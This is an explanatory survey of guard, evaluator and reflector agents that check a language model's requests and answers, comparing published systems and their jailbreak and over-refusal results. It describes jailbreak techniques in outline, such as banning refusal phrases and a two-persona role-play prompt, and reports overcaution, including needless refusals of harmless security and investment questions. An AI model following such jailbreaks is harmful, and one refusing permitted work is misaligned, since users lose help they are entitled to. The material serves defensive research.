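# Guard, Evaluator and Reflector Agents: Multi-Agent Safety Checks Around a Language Model

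## What are guard, evaluator and reflector agents?

Guard, evaluator and reflector agents are language models that check another language model, called the base model. The guard agent screens a request before the base model answers it. The evaluator agent judges the draft answer, and the reflector agent explains what is wrong with the draft and how to change it, so that the base model can try again. Developers add these agents to chatbots and to systems that act through software tools, hoping to stop harmful output without refusing harmless requests.

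Most base models already refuse some requests by themselves. After the initial training on large amounts of text, developers train them further to decline requests for bomb-making instructions, for example. Developers add checks outside the model because two kinds of error remain after this training.

### What refusal training leaves undone

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give an answer its developers trained it to refuse. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *AutoDefense*, attribute the jailbreaks they study to competing objectives. Training rewards a model for following instructions and also for avoiding harmful content, and the attacker writes a prompt that prevents it from doing both. For example, a model that refuses a plain request for bomb-making instructions may answer if the prompt also tells it never to use the phrases of a refusal.

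In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the British government's AI Security Institute reported finding universal jailbreaks, techniques that work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. In some areas, they had become harder to find. For biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects, an expert needed about 40 times as much effort against one model as against another from six months earlier. Protection still varied widely by provider and type of request.

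The opposite error is over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Waltz*, give the example of a user who asks how to steal someone's heart. Developers have largely fixed the simple cases. In August 2026, Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six production models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 7,664 prompts from public test sets. No model refused more than 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, an older set of harmless prompts with alarming wording. On FalseReject, a newer and harder set of harmless prompts, refusal rates ranged from 15.2% to 45.2%.

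*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found almost no correlation (−0.032) between over-refusal and compliance with harmful prompts across 21 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A model's refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to its safety. Airavata-7B, an Indian model, refused 40.70% of the harmless prompts in one test set and still answered 11.70% of the harmful ones unsafely, while Qwen-2.5-7B had both rates under 1%. None of the 21 is a current frontier model, and the two judge models that labelled the answers agreed much better about refusals than about harmful compliance, so the exact rates deserve less weight than the pattern. Within a single model, reducing one error probably increases the other, since a more cautious model should refuse more harmless prompts as well as more harmful ones. But models also differ in how well they tell the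 two kinds of prompt apart, and extra caution does not improve that.

A developer can respond with more training, or can leave the model unchanged and add checks around it. Luo and Laban (2025) argue for outside checks in their paper on *DialogGuard*, a system for judging replies in mental-health and other sensitive conversations. Such checks work even when the developer can reach the model only through a provider's interface, and the developer can update, stress-test and audit them separately. Zeng and colleagues point out that one well-tested defence can protect any number of different base models.

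Outside checks also make mistakes, though, and these can outnumber the base model's. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 runs behind a safety classifier, a single model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, Jordan found that the classifier stopped 17.4% of the prompts and the model itself refused a further 6.2%. The classifier therefore accounted for nearly three quarters of what a user would experience as the model's over-refusal. It stopped slightly fewer of the prompts in StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, at 16.3%. This may be because it targets only a few dangerous subjects and ignores the others that StrongREJECT covers.

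### The three roles

Papers in this field use many names for their agents, so an agent's name is a less reliable guide to its role than what it reads, what it returns and what its output can cause.

| Role | Reads | Returns | Can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard agent | the request, or an action that the system proposes to take | an instruction such as block, reframe or forward, sometimes with guidance for the answer | a refusal before any draft exists, a detour to another responder, or a pass |
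| Evaluator agent | the draft, usually together with the request | a label or a score | release of the draft, a block, or a further round |
| Reflector agent | the draft, the request and the results of earlier checks | a written account of the fault and its repair | a new draft |

*Agentic Moderation* (Ren, Dras and Naseem, 2025) describes a system with all three agents, built for models that take images as well as text. Its guard, the Shield, sorts requests into 45 policy categories, each with an action: block, reframe or forward. Unless the action is block, the Shield also lists what the answer should and should not do. The Evaluator then classifies the model's response as a completion, a refusal or a failure to follow the instruction, and grades completions from 1 to 5. The Reflector receives the request, the Shield's guidance and the response, and returns either the word "Safe" or a line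 of the form "Issue | Fix". Under its prompt, a proper refusal of a harmful request counts as safe.

The roles can overlap. The Reflector just described also evaluates, since it can return "Safe". In WaltzRL, Zhang and colleagues combine the evaluator and reflector into a single feedback agent, which returns its reasoning, two true-or-false labels and a piece of advice. Only the advice reaches the base model. One label records whether the draft is unsafe, and the other records whether it is an over-refusal. The second label is needed because an evaluator that looks only for unsafe content will pass every needless refusal, since a refusal contains nothing dangerous.

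Zeng and colleagues withhold the user's prompt from their evaluators because jailbreak text that worked on the base model might also work on them. But an evaluator that sees only "I can't help with that" cannot tell whether the refusal was right.

The agents are often a single underlying language model, the backbone, which plays each part under a different system prompt, the standing instruction that a developer places ahead of the conversation. In *AegisLLM*, a guard routes each request either to an agent that answers or to one that refuses. Cai, Shabihi and colleagues describe the system's agents as "potentially instantiated from a shared backbone LLM". Zhang and colleagues start both of their agents from the same Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and the two become different through training. Without such training, a system of four agents may contain one model and four sets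 of instructions. Splitting the work can still help because each call has a narrower task, but it does not by itself add a check by a model with different weaknesses.

### The general loop

Put together, the roles form a loop. The version below is a composite, and most published systems leave out some part of it.

```
answer(request, max_rounds):
    action, guidance = guard(request)
    if action is BLOCK:
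        return refusal

    draft = base_model(request, guidance)
    rounds = 0

    loop:
        verdict = evaluator(request, draft)
        if verdict is OK:
            return draft
        if rounds == max_rounds:
            return refusal
        feedback = reflector(request, draft, guidance, verdict)
        draft = base_model(request, guidance, draft, feedback)
        rounds = rounds + 1
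```

A revision round consists of judgement, feedback and a new draft. The loop ends when the evaluator approves a draft or the rounds run out. If they run out, the user gets a fallback refusal. If the evaluator approves the first draft, the request takes three model calls (guard, base model, evaluator), and a single revision brings the total to six.

Some systems depart from this scheme. Zhang and colleagues use no guard in front and allow only one round of feedback, after which the revised answer goes to the user without being judged again. This saves a call, but a bad revision will not be caught. After a failed judgement, AegisLLM returns the request to the guard instead of redrafting the answer. The guard now has the evaluator's verdict and can send the request to the refusing agent. Ren and colleagues describe a cycle that continues until the response is safe, though they report that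 one reflection was enough in most cases.

### One request through the loop

Suppose someone asks which household cleaning products never to mix. The question is about avoiding an accident, but an answer has to name the combinations that give off poisonous gas, and the words alone could trigger an overly sensitive filter.

A guard like the one Ren's group built would return "reframe". Its guidance might tell the base model to name the dangerous pairs, explain what to do after accidental exposure, and leave out anything that would help someone produce the gas deliberately. The first draft might correctly warn against combining bleach with ammonia or acidic cleaners, but end with a paragraph on the conditions that release the most gas. The evaluator would label this draft unsafe, and the reflector would return something like "Issue: the last paragraph explains how to increase the gas. Fix: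 delete it, keep the warnings, add first-aid advice." The base model would then revise the draft, the evaluator would approve it, and the user would receive the list after one revision round.

A block-only system has fewer options. If its guard reacts to the mention of toxic fumes, the user gets a refusal at once. If the guard lets the question through, the evaluator finds the bad paragraph and the system discards the whole answer, including the warnings. Zeng and colleagues configured AutoDefense this way, replacing any flagged response with a fixed refusal.

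Now suppose that the base model had flatly refused to discuss mixing chemicals. An evaluator with a label for over-refusal would send the draft back, and the reflector could point out that the user wants to prevent an accident. The block-only system would classify the refusal as harmless and deliver it. A blocker can only replace answers with refusals, so adding one can raise over-refusal but can't lower it. When Zhang and colleagues put Llama Guard 4, Meta's safety classifier, behind an untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, average attack success fell from 26.5% to 9.0% and average over-refusal rose from 25.7% to 29.8%. Many developers would accept that trade-off, but the reflector is meant to reduce attack success without increasing over-refusal.

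After a block, some systems ask the model to try again without telling it what was wrong. *RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) compared this with guided revision on 426 outputs that had scored below its pass mark. With blind retries, 49.1% passed within three attempts. When a dedicated safety-tuned model rewrote the outputs using the evaluator's feedback, 96.9% passed, but average usefulness fell from 4.70 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. When the original model received the feedback and repaired its own answer, 60.3% passed and usefulness held steady at 4.78. The comparison comes from a company that sells the product, and the company used its own scoring both to guide the rewrites and to decide whether they had succeeded. The results also have little to do with danger in the narrow sense, because the score covers eight qualities, including transparency and inclusivity, and only 0.9%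 of all outputs failed on safety. They do support the conclusions that telling a model what was wrong helps it more than a blind retry does, and that a rewrite can pass its check by becoming less useful.

### Counting the errors

Three rates recur in this literature. The attack success rate is the share of harmful or adversarial prompts that end in an unsafe answer. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that end in a refusal, whichever part of the system issued it. The false positive rate applies only to a checker and is the share of safe items it marks as unsafe. The invented counts below, for 50 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones that look risky, show how the rates relate. In this example, every draft written for a harmless prompt is safe, including drafts that refuse.

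| System | Unsafe answers to harmful prompts (attack success rate) | Refusals of harmless prompts (over-refusal rate) | Safe drafts wrongly flagged (false positive rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 15 of 50 (30%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | no checker |
| Base model with a block-only checker | 3 of 50 (6%) | 38 of 200 (19%) | 18 of 200 (9%) |
| System that refuses everything | 0 of 50 (0%) | 200 of 200 (100%) | 200 of 200 (100%) |

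The checker wrongly flags 18 drafts, which adds 18 refusals to the 20 that the base model had already written. A system that revises would instead send those drafts back for rewriting, which need not produce any refusals, though each rewrite would take time. Researchers track this extra work with the feedback trigger rate, the share of prompts on which the feedback agent asks for a revision.

The system in the last row has a perfect attack success rate but is useless. Real results can be misleading in a similar, less extreme way. Ren and colleagues summarise their experiments as a 7 to 19% reduction in attack success, but their figures for individual models are more mixed. With the Shield and Reflector together, the rate fell from 68% to 53% on LLaVA-1.5, stayed at 63% on Qwen2.5-7B and rose from 6% to 23% on LLaMA 3.2 Vision. LLaMA's rate was probably low at first because the model often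 failed to follow prompts. Without the agents, it failed to follow 73% of them, a category that includes irrelevant and nonsensical replies, and a nonsensical reply cannot count as a successful attack. With the agents, that share dropped to 39%, and the model both refused more often and complied more often with harmful requests.

The rates also depend on how a researcher identifies refusals. Zeng and colleagues search for typical refusal phrases when they count false positives. When they measure attack success, they also have GPT-4 judge the replies in which the search finds no such phrase. Phrase matching can both overcount and undercount refusals. In Jordan's August 2026 tests, it counted GPT-5 mini as refusing 32.8% of all prompts, but two judge models that read the full replies agreed on only 20.9%, because GPT-5 mini often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered anyway. Opus 5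 declines in a more conversational style, and phrase matching put its refusals at 7.0%, while the judges' figure was 11.5%. Differences of a few points between papers that count refusals differently therefore mean very little.

### Where the designs came from

Models were already being used to criticise and revise their own text before these multi-agent systems appeared. In late 2022 researchers at Anthropic presented Constitutional AI, in which a model critiques its answers against a list of written principles and rewrites them. The rewritten answers become training data, so the critique takes place during training and not while a user waits, as Verma and colleagues note. In Self-Refine, from 2023, a single model drafts an answer, comments on it and rewrites it when responding, with no further training. In Reflexion, from the same year, an agent writes down why an attempt failed and keeps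 the note for the next attempt. Checkers that only attach labels developed separately. OpenAI offered developers a trained moderation classifier, and in 2023 Meta released the first Llama Guard, a language model fine-tuned to classify prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. The AutoDefense system of 2024 instead used general-purpose models with role prompts for this labelling, and split the judgement of a single answer among up to three of them.

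## Does a panel of judging agents catch more harmful answers than one judge?

In AutoDefense (2024), Zeng and colleagues gave the same checking job to one, two and three agents on nine different backbone models, so their results help separate the effect of better instructions from the effect of more agents. The paper is otherwise mainly of historical interest, because it protected GPT-3.5 and its agents ran on models from 2023.

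### One judgement in three steps

AutoDefense checks the base model's answer before the user sees it. An input agent first places the answer in a template, next to a content policy from OpenAI's website. An intention analyser identifies the answer's purpose, a prompt analyser infers what request could have produced it, and a judge reads both analyses and labels the answer valid or invalid. A coordinator calls these agents in a fixed order and sends each one a short reminder of its role along with the earlier agents' output. The agents do not see each other's system prompts.

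None of them sees the user's prompt either, which keeps any jailbreak text away from them. Instead, the prompt analyser infers the request from the answer. A jailbreak consists mostly of instructions about how to answer, such as a ban on the word "cannot", and these leave few traces in the answer, but advice on forging an identity card still reveals what the user asked for. The prompt analyser can therefore recover a plain version of the request, which a safety-trained model should more easily recognise as harmful. GPT-3.5, for example, gave harmful answers to 2.82% of the test questions when Zeng's group asked them directly, and to 55.74% when they added a jailbreak.

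### Most of the gain needed only one agent

The main test used 390 harmful questions from 13 areas, including illegal activity and hate speech. The jailbreak banned the words used in typical refusals and told the model to begin its answer with "Certainly! Here is". GPT-3.5 answered each question five times.

A single LLaMA-2-13B agent that worked through all three steps in one reply cut attack success from 55.74% to 9.44%. Three LLaMA-2-13B agents with separate tasks cut it to 7.95%, about 1.5 percentage points lower. The steps probably mattered more than dividing them among agents. Self Defense, an older method that also asks a model to judge a finished answer, left attack success at 43.64%, and Zeng and colleagues credit their structured analysis for the difference.

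With this backbone, using three agents instead of one also lowered the false positive rate, from 9.24% to 6.76% on 1,000 ordinary questions and answers from the Alpaca dataset. With most of the other backbones, three agents did not improve on both measures.

| Backbone of the agents | Attack success with one, two and three agents (%) | False positives with one, two and three agents (%) |
|---|---|---|
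| GPT-3.5 | 7.44, 12.87, 13.95 | 4.44, 1.00, 0.96 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 10.87, 3.49, 3.13 | 17.16, 40.26, 37.32 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 9.44, 8.77, 7.95 | 9.24, 6.58, 6.76 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 11.69, 10.92, 6.05 | 3.00, 5.34, 13.12 |
| Mistral-7B | 12.31, 21.95, 22.82 | 3.98, 0.36, 0.60 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 11.59, 14.05, 12.77 | 2.22, 0.32, 0.44 |
| Vicuna-7B | 13.33, 18.21, 22.31 | 37.84, 5.18, 2.40 |
| Vicuna-13B | 26.00, 26.72, 26.15 | 2.88, 0.30, 0.38 |
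| Vicuna-33B | 28.31, 28.67, 23.59 | 2.40, 0.72, 1.64 |

Going from one agent to three reduced both attack success and false positives only for LLaMA-2-13B and Vicuna-33B. For the other seven backbones, one fell and the other rose. The smallest and largest LLaMA-2 models became stricter, while GPT-3.5 and both Mistral models became more lenient. This looks more like a change in how readily the system labels answers "invalid" than a better ability to tell harmful answers from safe ones. Overall accuracy rose for six of the nine backbones and fell for three. With Vicuna-7B, it rose from 69% to 92%, as false positives fell by 35 points and attack success rose by 9.

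Zeng's group also tested the defense on two other base models. Against a role-play jailbreak on Vicuna-13B, attack success fell from 64.87% to 5.23% with one agent and to 5.38% with three. On Mixtral, it fell from 40.77% to 10.31% with one agent and to 9.84% with three, but the single agent's result varied by about 1.5 points between runs. Neither test shows a clear advantage for the larger panel.

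Where splitting does help, Zeng and colleagues think the reason is that weaker models skip steps when a prompt asks for several at once. The timings fit this explanation. On the same graphics processor, one LLaMA-2-13B agent took 2.81 seconds per answer and three took 6.95. But the larger panel therefore spent about two and a half times as long on each answer, and the study did not test a single agent made to reason for that long.

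In one of the paper's examples, a user asks which stocks to buy for maximum returns, and GPT-3.5 names five large technology companies. The single agent passes the answer, while the three-agent system blocks it because giving investment advice without a licence can be illegal. The test's definition of "harmful" extends well beyond bombs and forged documents, so the paper counts the block as a success, though many developers would call it a false alarm.

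Adding a different kind of model to the panel also cut false positives sharply. With three agents, all LLaMA-2-7B under different instructions, the system wrongly blocked 37.32% of safe answers. Zeng's group then added a fourth agent, the safety classifier Llama Guard, which had different training. It pairs the actual answer with each request that the prompt analyser has guessed, labels the pairs, and reports to the judge. False positives dropped to 6.80%, but attack success rose from 3.13% to 11.08%. A single LLaMA-2-7B agent had almost the same attack success as the four-agent system, at 10.87%, but far more false positives, at 17.16%.

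### What a reproduction found in 2025

In *Evaluating Multi-Agent Defences Against Jailbreaking Attacks on Large Language Models*, Wit and Pang (2025) set out to repeat the experiment with newer models and more attacks. The only newer model was the grader, GPT-4.1, which supplied the reference labels. GPT-3.5 still wrote the answers and played all the agents, so the study does not show how AutoDefense would perform with current models.

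The experiment used the original jailbreak and two others from a public collection, BetterDan and JB, each with 390 questions. The paper calls an ethical answer "positive", which reverses the usual meaning of false positives and false negatives, so the counts below avoid those labels.

| Jailbreak | Harmful answers passed by one, two and three agents | Safe answers blocked by one, two and three agents |
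|---|---|---|
| Original | 5, 36 and 41 of 190 | 27, 7 and 2 of 200 |
| BetterDan | 5, 29 and 31 of 116 | 200, 26 and 3 of 274 |
| JB | 6, 82 and 139 of 215 | 110, 40 and 19 of 175 |

With every jailbreak, more agents let more harmful answers through and blocked fewer safe ones. This confirms the GPT-3.5 row of the original results, where attack success also rose with the number of agents, but weakens the claim that adding agents generally improves the defence. The tradeoff was clearly worthwhile for BetterDan, where total mistakes fell from 205 to 34. Total mistakes rose from 32 to 43 for the original attack and from 116 to 158 for JB.

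JB asks the model to reply twice, first as itself and then as a character without rules. In one case, the first reply refuses to help plan a prison escape and the second agrees to help. The two-agent system classified the whole answer as ethical because of the refusal at the start. Wit and Pang suggest that dividing the task may leave each agent with too little of the context. However, their single agent also had a different kind of prompt, and it gave its verdict without first inferring the intention and the request. The comparison therefore changes both the instructions and the number of agents.

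Some of the recorded mistakes are also debatable. GPT-4.1 labelled a list of programming languages used in malware as harmful, while the agents classed it as educational. It accepted a list of pornography sites that the agents had blocked. These disagreements are unlikely to explain a rise from 6 to 139 missed answers, but they make small differences hard to interpret.

### Judges that argue

In AutoDefense, each agent passes its work to the next, and no agent challenges it. Later designs assign an agent to find faults in a verdict, on the theory that it will notice what a single judge misses.

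*RADAR* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) divides the judging by type of risk. An auditor looks for explicit breaches of safety rules, and a vulnerability detector looks for danger that depends on context. A critic then challenges both opinions, and the auditor and detector revise them. After at most three rounds, an arbiter reads the whole exchange and decides. The auditor runs on GPT-5, the detector on Grok-3, the critic on Llama-3.1-8B and the arbiter on DeepSeek-R1.

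In the paper's worked example, a user asks how to make "magic water" that lets people see their ancestors, and a model mentions a "prophet's tea" and recommends books on herbalism. The auditor finds no forbidden content and calls the answer safe. The detector takes "magic water" to be a euphemism for a drug. The critic tells the auditor that it relied too much on keywords, and the auditor changes its verdict to unsafe.

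Other systems copy a courtroom more closely, with one agent arguing that the answer is dangerous and another defending it. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) searches a store of policy documents for the passages most similar to the answer, and both agents must base their arguments on those passages. After two rounds, a judge gives one to three points for breach of policy and one to three for practical danger. A total of 5 or 6 means unsafe, 4 means borderline, and anything lower means safe.

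*Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate designed for small models, which tend to drift off topic in long exchanges. The system first screens out obvious refusals. It then picks the five safety aspects most relevant to the case, and the critic, defender and judge must all keep to them. It can also remove meaningless strings that an attack has left in the answer. The debate ends early if both sides agree on the level of risk or start repeating themselves. The judge gives a score out of ten.

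DialogGuard checks answers for five kinds of harm: privacy violations, discrimination, manipulation, psychological harm and insults. Luo and Laban compared four ways to judge the same answer. The first uses a single judge. In the second, called correction, a second agent reads the first agent's score and reasons before giving its own score. The third is a debate in which two agents speak in random order for up to two rounds, then a judge scores the exchange five times and the median score counts. The fourth takes the majority of 10, 20 or 40 separate judgements by one model.

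All four systems have so far graded recorded answers, whereas AutoDefense is a filter that decides what a waiting user receives. A slow verdict does little harm when researchers are measuring how often an attack works or an auditor is inspecting a chatbot. Chen and colleagues leave real-time use to future work because of the computing their debate needs. Suleymanov and colleagues present CourtGuard as a possible defence, but they tested it on recorded answers and name its delay as a limitation. In the July 2026 version of DialogGuard, Luo and Laban describe it as support for human decisions and not as an automatic moderator.

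The AutoDefense tests also used answers generated beforehand, so the difference is more in the intended use than in the evidence. None of these experiments tested the panel against an attacker who could keep changing the prompt until the judges let a harmful answer through.

### Accuracy against a single judge

RADAR reports the largest gains. Chen's group attacked several chat models, selected 800 difficult answers from the logs and had human experts label them. RADAR judged 97.4% of them correctly, compared with 90.2% for Llama Guard 3, the best single evaluator, and 89.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, the best general-purpose model. The paper's headline figure, a 28.87% relative improvement, matches the result on another dataset, DiaSafety, where accuracy rose 17.7 percentage points, from 61.3% to 79.0%. On a third dataset of human attempts to provoke harmful answers, the gain was 4.7 points.

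The score on the 800 hard cases may be somewhat too high, because the group used the same cases to choose the number of rounds and agents. Adding agents did not help much on these cases, and accuracy fell slightly with three auditors and three detectors.

Chen's group also argue that a panel of different models avoids the bias of a model judging its own answers. Each of the four models missed at least 11.4% more unsafe answers than RADAR did when grading its own answers. But RADAR beats single judges in general, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of self-judging. GPT-5 judged only 76.0% of its own answers correctly, but Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on them, at 66.5%, so GPT-5's answers may have been harder to judge.

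The largest test set, HAJailBench from Lin and colleagues, contains 11,100 human-labelled answers, collected with 12 attack methods from 11 model configurations. The attacks varied in strength, from adding a meaningless suffix to a request, which succeeded less than 7% of the time, to the best attack over several turns of conversation, which succeeded 58.8% of the time. Lin's group measured how well judges agreed with the human labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Their debate using Qwen3-14B, a small open model, scored 0.733, while GPT-4o as a single judge scored 0.759 and cost a little over twice as much.

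A panel of small models can thus come close to one larger model. GPT-4o may also have had a slight advantage, because the researchers used its scores to help choose which human labels to recheck. The people who made the final decisions did not see those scores, but human errors that matched GPT-4o's scores were less likely to be rechecked.

Suleymanov's group tested CourtGuard on samples of 50 to 450 answers from each of eight test sets. A plain single judge on Llama-3-70B had an average accuracy of 63%. A single judge that had to reason before answering reached 86%, and so did CourtGuard after two rounds of debate on the same model. With GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the plain judge scored 83%, the reasoning judge 85% and CourtGuard 87%. As with AutoDefense, better instructions for one judge accounted for most or all of the improvement with Llama, and about half of it with GPT-OSS.

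Differences of one or two points are also unreliable here. Each test set counts equally in the average, so two answers in the set of 50 can move the average by half a point. Some labels are doubtful. Suleymanov and colleagues found an answer, marked as safe in the original dataset, that recommended cinnamon and raw eggs to treat diabetes.

The stronger argument for CourtGuard is that its owner can change the rules without training a model. When Suleymanov's group replaced the safety policies with Wikipedia's rules on vandalism, the system judged 90 of 100 edits correctly. But GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a single policy-following model, also scored 90%, so swapping policies does not require a debate.

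### Separating the debate from the extra computing

A panel makes more model calls than a single judge, and the extra calls might improve accuracy even without any division of roles. Majority voting is a rough control for this, because it also uses extra calls but the judges do not read one another's arguments. In the table below, the single-judge figure for RADAR comes from the best of its four models. The DialogGuard figures are averages over the five kinds of harm, and the vote is the version with 10 judgements.

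| Study and test | One judge (%) | Majority vote (%) | Debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 800 hard cases | 89.6 | 91.8 | 97.4 |
| Suleymanov and colleagues, eight sets, Llama-3-70B | 86 | 86 | 86 |
| Suleymanov and colleagues, eight sets, GPT-OSS-20B | 85 | 86 | 87 |
| Suleymanov and colleagues, human-checked attacks, GPT-OSS-20B | 78.8 | 78.1 | 91.4 |
| Luo and Laban, five harms, DeepSeek | 80.0 | 79.8 | 72.6 |

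Voting never adds much, even when the votes come from four different models, so extra model calls alone probably don't explain the two large gains from debate. However, none of these comparisons uses equal amounts of computation. RADAR's vote takes four calls, while three full rounds of debate and a final verdict take ten.

Assigned roles seem to account for most of RADAR's advantage. When the same four models debated freely under one shared prompt, accuracy was 92.6%, less than a percentage point above voting. Accuracy was 4.8 points higher with specialised roles, but that version also replaced the final vote with an arbiter that had read the whole debate, so some of the gain may come from the arbiter.

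CourtGuard's large gain on the human-checked attacks may simply be because its agents could read the safety policy that the annotators used to label the answers. That policy comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and the single judge and the voters in the table had no access to it. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, whose prompt follows the same policy, reached 91.9% without any debate. However, JailJudge, an older multi-agent system, also reached 91.9% with GPT-OSS-20B, so a system can score high without reading the retrieved policy.

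Another CourtGuard experiment supports the same conclusion. On the JailJudge test set, a baseline without retrieved policies scored 81.7% with GPT-OSS-20B. Debate over the MLCommons policy alone raised this to 84.0%, and adding OpenAI's usage policies raised it to 88.7%. With Llama-3-70B, debate over the MLCommons policy scored a point below the baseline, and the improvement again came from adding OpenAI's policies. Adding a second round of debate made less difference than adding policies. It helped Llama slightly but not GPT-OSS.

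Lin and colleagues come closest to a comparison at equal cost, but they compare two kinds of panel. On Qwen3-14B, their debate cost about 41 cents per thousand answers and JailJudge about 43 cents, at summer 2025 prices. Agreement with the human labels was 0.733 for the debate and 0.555 for JailJudge, so one way of organising a panel can be much better than another for about the same money. The comparison does not show how well a single Qwen3-14B judge would have done with that budget.

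DialogGuard shows that debate can also make a judge worse. With DeepSeek, debate caught 95% of privacy violations, compared with 70% for a single judge, but it also raised the share of safe answers flagged from 11% to about 46%. When judging psychological harm, Qwen-Plus flagged 55% of safe answers alone and 93% after a debate. An agent whose task is to argue that a reply is risky can raise an objection to almost any reply. Luo and Laban therefore recommend debate for screening, where a missed case matters more than a false alarm, and correction as the default.

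Correction raised DeepSeek's average accuracy from 80.0% to 84.7% with only two calls, while 40 votes left it at 79.7%. The gain may come partly from having a second agent review the first agent's work instead of repeating it, and partly from making the first agent explain itself. Unlike the ordinary single judge, the first agent in a correction pair has to write down its reasons as well as a score. When Luo and Laban varied how much each agent's score counted, from nothing to everything, agreement with the human labels changed only mildly, even though the second agent has no influence at one end of that range.

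## What do a guard at the input and an evaluator at the output achieve together?

The panels described so far judge an answer after a model has written it. AegisLLM also screens the request beforehand, so it can refuse without producing a draft. Cai and colleagues, at the University of Maryland and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, built it to resist jailbreaks and to stop a model from revealing what it knows about dangerous subjects.

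### How a request moves through the system

The guard agent, which the paper calls the orchestrator, sends unsafe requests to the deflector, which refuses them, and safe ones to the responder, an ordinary language model. If the evaluator rejects the responder's draft, the request goes back to the guard for a second decision.

In the paper's example, a user asks for effective ways to visualise the stages of a cybersecurity incident. The guard finds nothing wrong and passes the question on. The responder explains the kill chain, a standard description of the steps in a computer attack. The evaluator decides that these steps are sensitive and sends the request back to the guard, which marks it unsafe. The user receives an apology and a refusal to discuss security exploits or vulnerabilities.

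Cai and colleagues present this refusal as a success, but it is hard to defend for an ordinary chatbot. Introductory security courses cover the kill chain, and defenders use it to plan and report on their work. Someone who wants to chart an incident is probably preparing such a report. The refusal also leaves the actual question about charts and diagrams unanswered.

Whether the evaluator made a mistake depends on its policy, and AegisLLM has a different one for each job. Under the jailbreak policy, the agents should flag content only if it directly promotes or facilitates harm, and should allow education, so the refusal is an error. The policy for hiding knowledge is a list of subjects. Its cybersecurity entries include exploitation, reconnaissance and even "background knowledge", so the refusal is correct under that policy. An operator who needs a model to stay silent on a whole subject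 might accept this, but the list does not distinguish attackers from defenders.

The system the researchers tested is simpler than their general description. In the description, the deflector can also return a cleaned-up version of an answer, but in the code it uses no language model and returns a fixed refusal, or a random option if the question is multiple choice. The description also has the evaluator read the request together with the draft, but in the code the evaluator's prompt contains only the draft. Like the judges in AutoDefense, the evaluator therefore has to assess an answer without the user's request.

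### Letting a program write the prompts

The guard and the evaluator are only as good as their prompts, and Cai and colleagues improved these automatically with DSPy, an open toolkit for building and tuning systems of language models. For each agent, the process runs as follows:

1. The researchers collect labelled examples. For the jailbreak tests, they took 50 prompts from StrongREJECT, which they labelled unsafe, and 50 from PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, which they labelled safe.
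2. The agent classifies a batch of examples using its current prompt. The program compares its verdicts with the labels and averages the results into one score for that prompt.
3. A language model proposes changes. It can reword the instructions, and it can add or remove demonstrations, which are solved examples inside the prompt.
4. The program chooses what to try next by Bayesian optimisation. From the scores so far, it estimates which untried combinations of instructions and demonstrations are likely to do well, tests one, and updates its estimates. At the end it keeps the prompt with the best score.

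This changes no model weights, and according to Cai and colleagues it takes 20 training examples and fewer than 300 model calls. The figure of 20 somewhat understates the labeled data needed, because the researchers split each sample of 100 into 20 examples for training and 80 for validation, and the validation examples need labels too.

In the tuned jailbreak prompts for Llama-3-8B, the search made the guard's instructions very plain. They tell it to determine whether the input is harmful and explain why. The written policy still follows these instructions, and ten demonstrations come before the policy. Seven are harmless, including a question about shipping a ring from China. Three are harmful, including a request, in disguised spelling, to make a weapon from a toothbrush and a razor blade. Much of the improvement probably comes from these demonstrations.

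Of the evaluator's ten demonstrations, the three labelled "unsafe" are mislabelled, since two are polite refusals and one is blank. A needless refusal to discuss a safe and legal route to immortality is labelled "safe", so each answer was probably given the label of the request that prompted it. This may do little damage in practice, because an evaluator that rejects a refusal only causes another refusal. But none of the demonstrations shows a harmful answer correctly labelled "unsafe". The only such answer in the evaluator's prompt is a defence of the Holocaust in the instructions.

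### Results against jailbreaks

The jailbreak tests used Llama-3-8B as the base model. StrongREJECT scores each answer on how far it fulfils a harmful request, so a lower average is better. On PHTest, where every prompt should get an answer, the researchers counted full compliance, full refusals and partial refusals.

| System | StrongREJECT score | Full compliance on PHTest (%) | Partial refusals (%) | Full refusals (%) |
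|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B alone | 0.078 | 85.8 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| With AegisLLM | 0.038 | 88.5 | 3.6 | 7.9 |
| With Circuit Breaker | 0.022 | 40.3 | 8.8 | 50.9 |
| With Self-Examination | 0.030 | 49.0 | 5.0 | 46.0 |
| With Self-Reminders | 0.015 | 32.6 | 11.7 | 55.7 |

Circuit Breaker retrains the model so that harmful topics disrupt its internal processing. Self-Examination asks another copy of the model whether an answer is harmful, and Self-Reminders adds a warning to the user's prompt. All three scored better than AegisLLM against attacks but refused about half of the harmless prompts. AegisLLM is much more usable than these three methods, based on the figures in the table. It matched the safety classifier Llama Guard 3, which scored 0.039.

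The fall from 0.078 to 0.038 is the 51% improvement that Cai and colleagues report in their abstract. It is small in absolute terms because Llama-3-8B already resisted most of the attacks. In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend judging a defence by what it adds to the model's own safety training. They found that this added protection varies greatly with the model and the attack. AegisLLM's jailbreak results cover only one base model.

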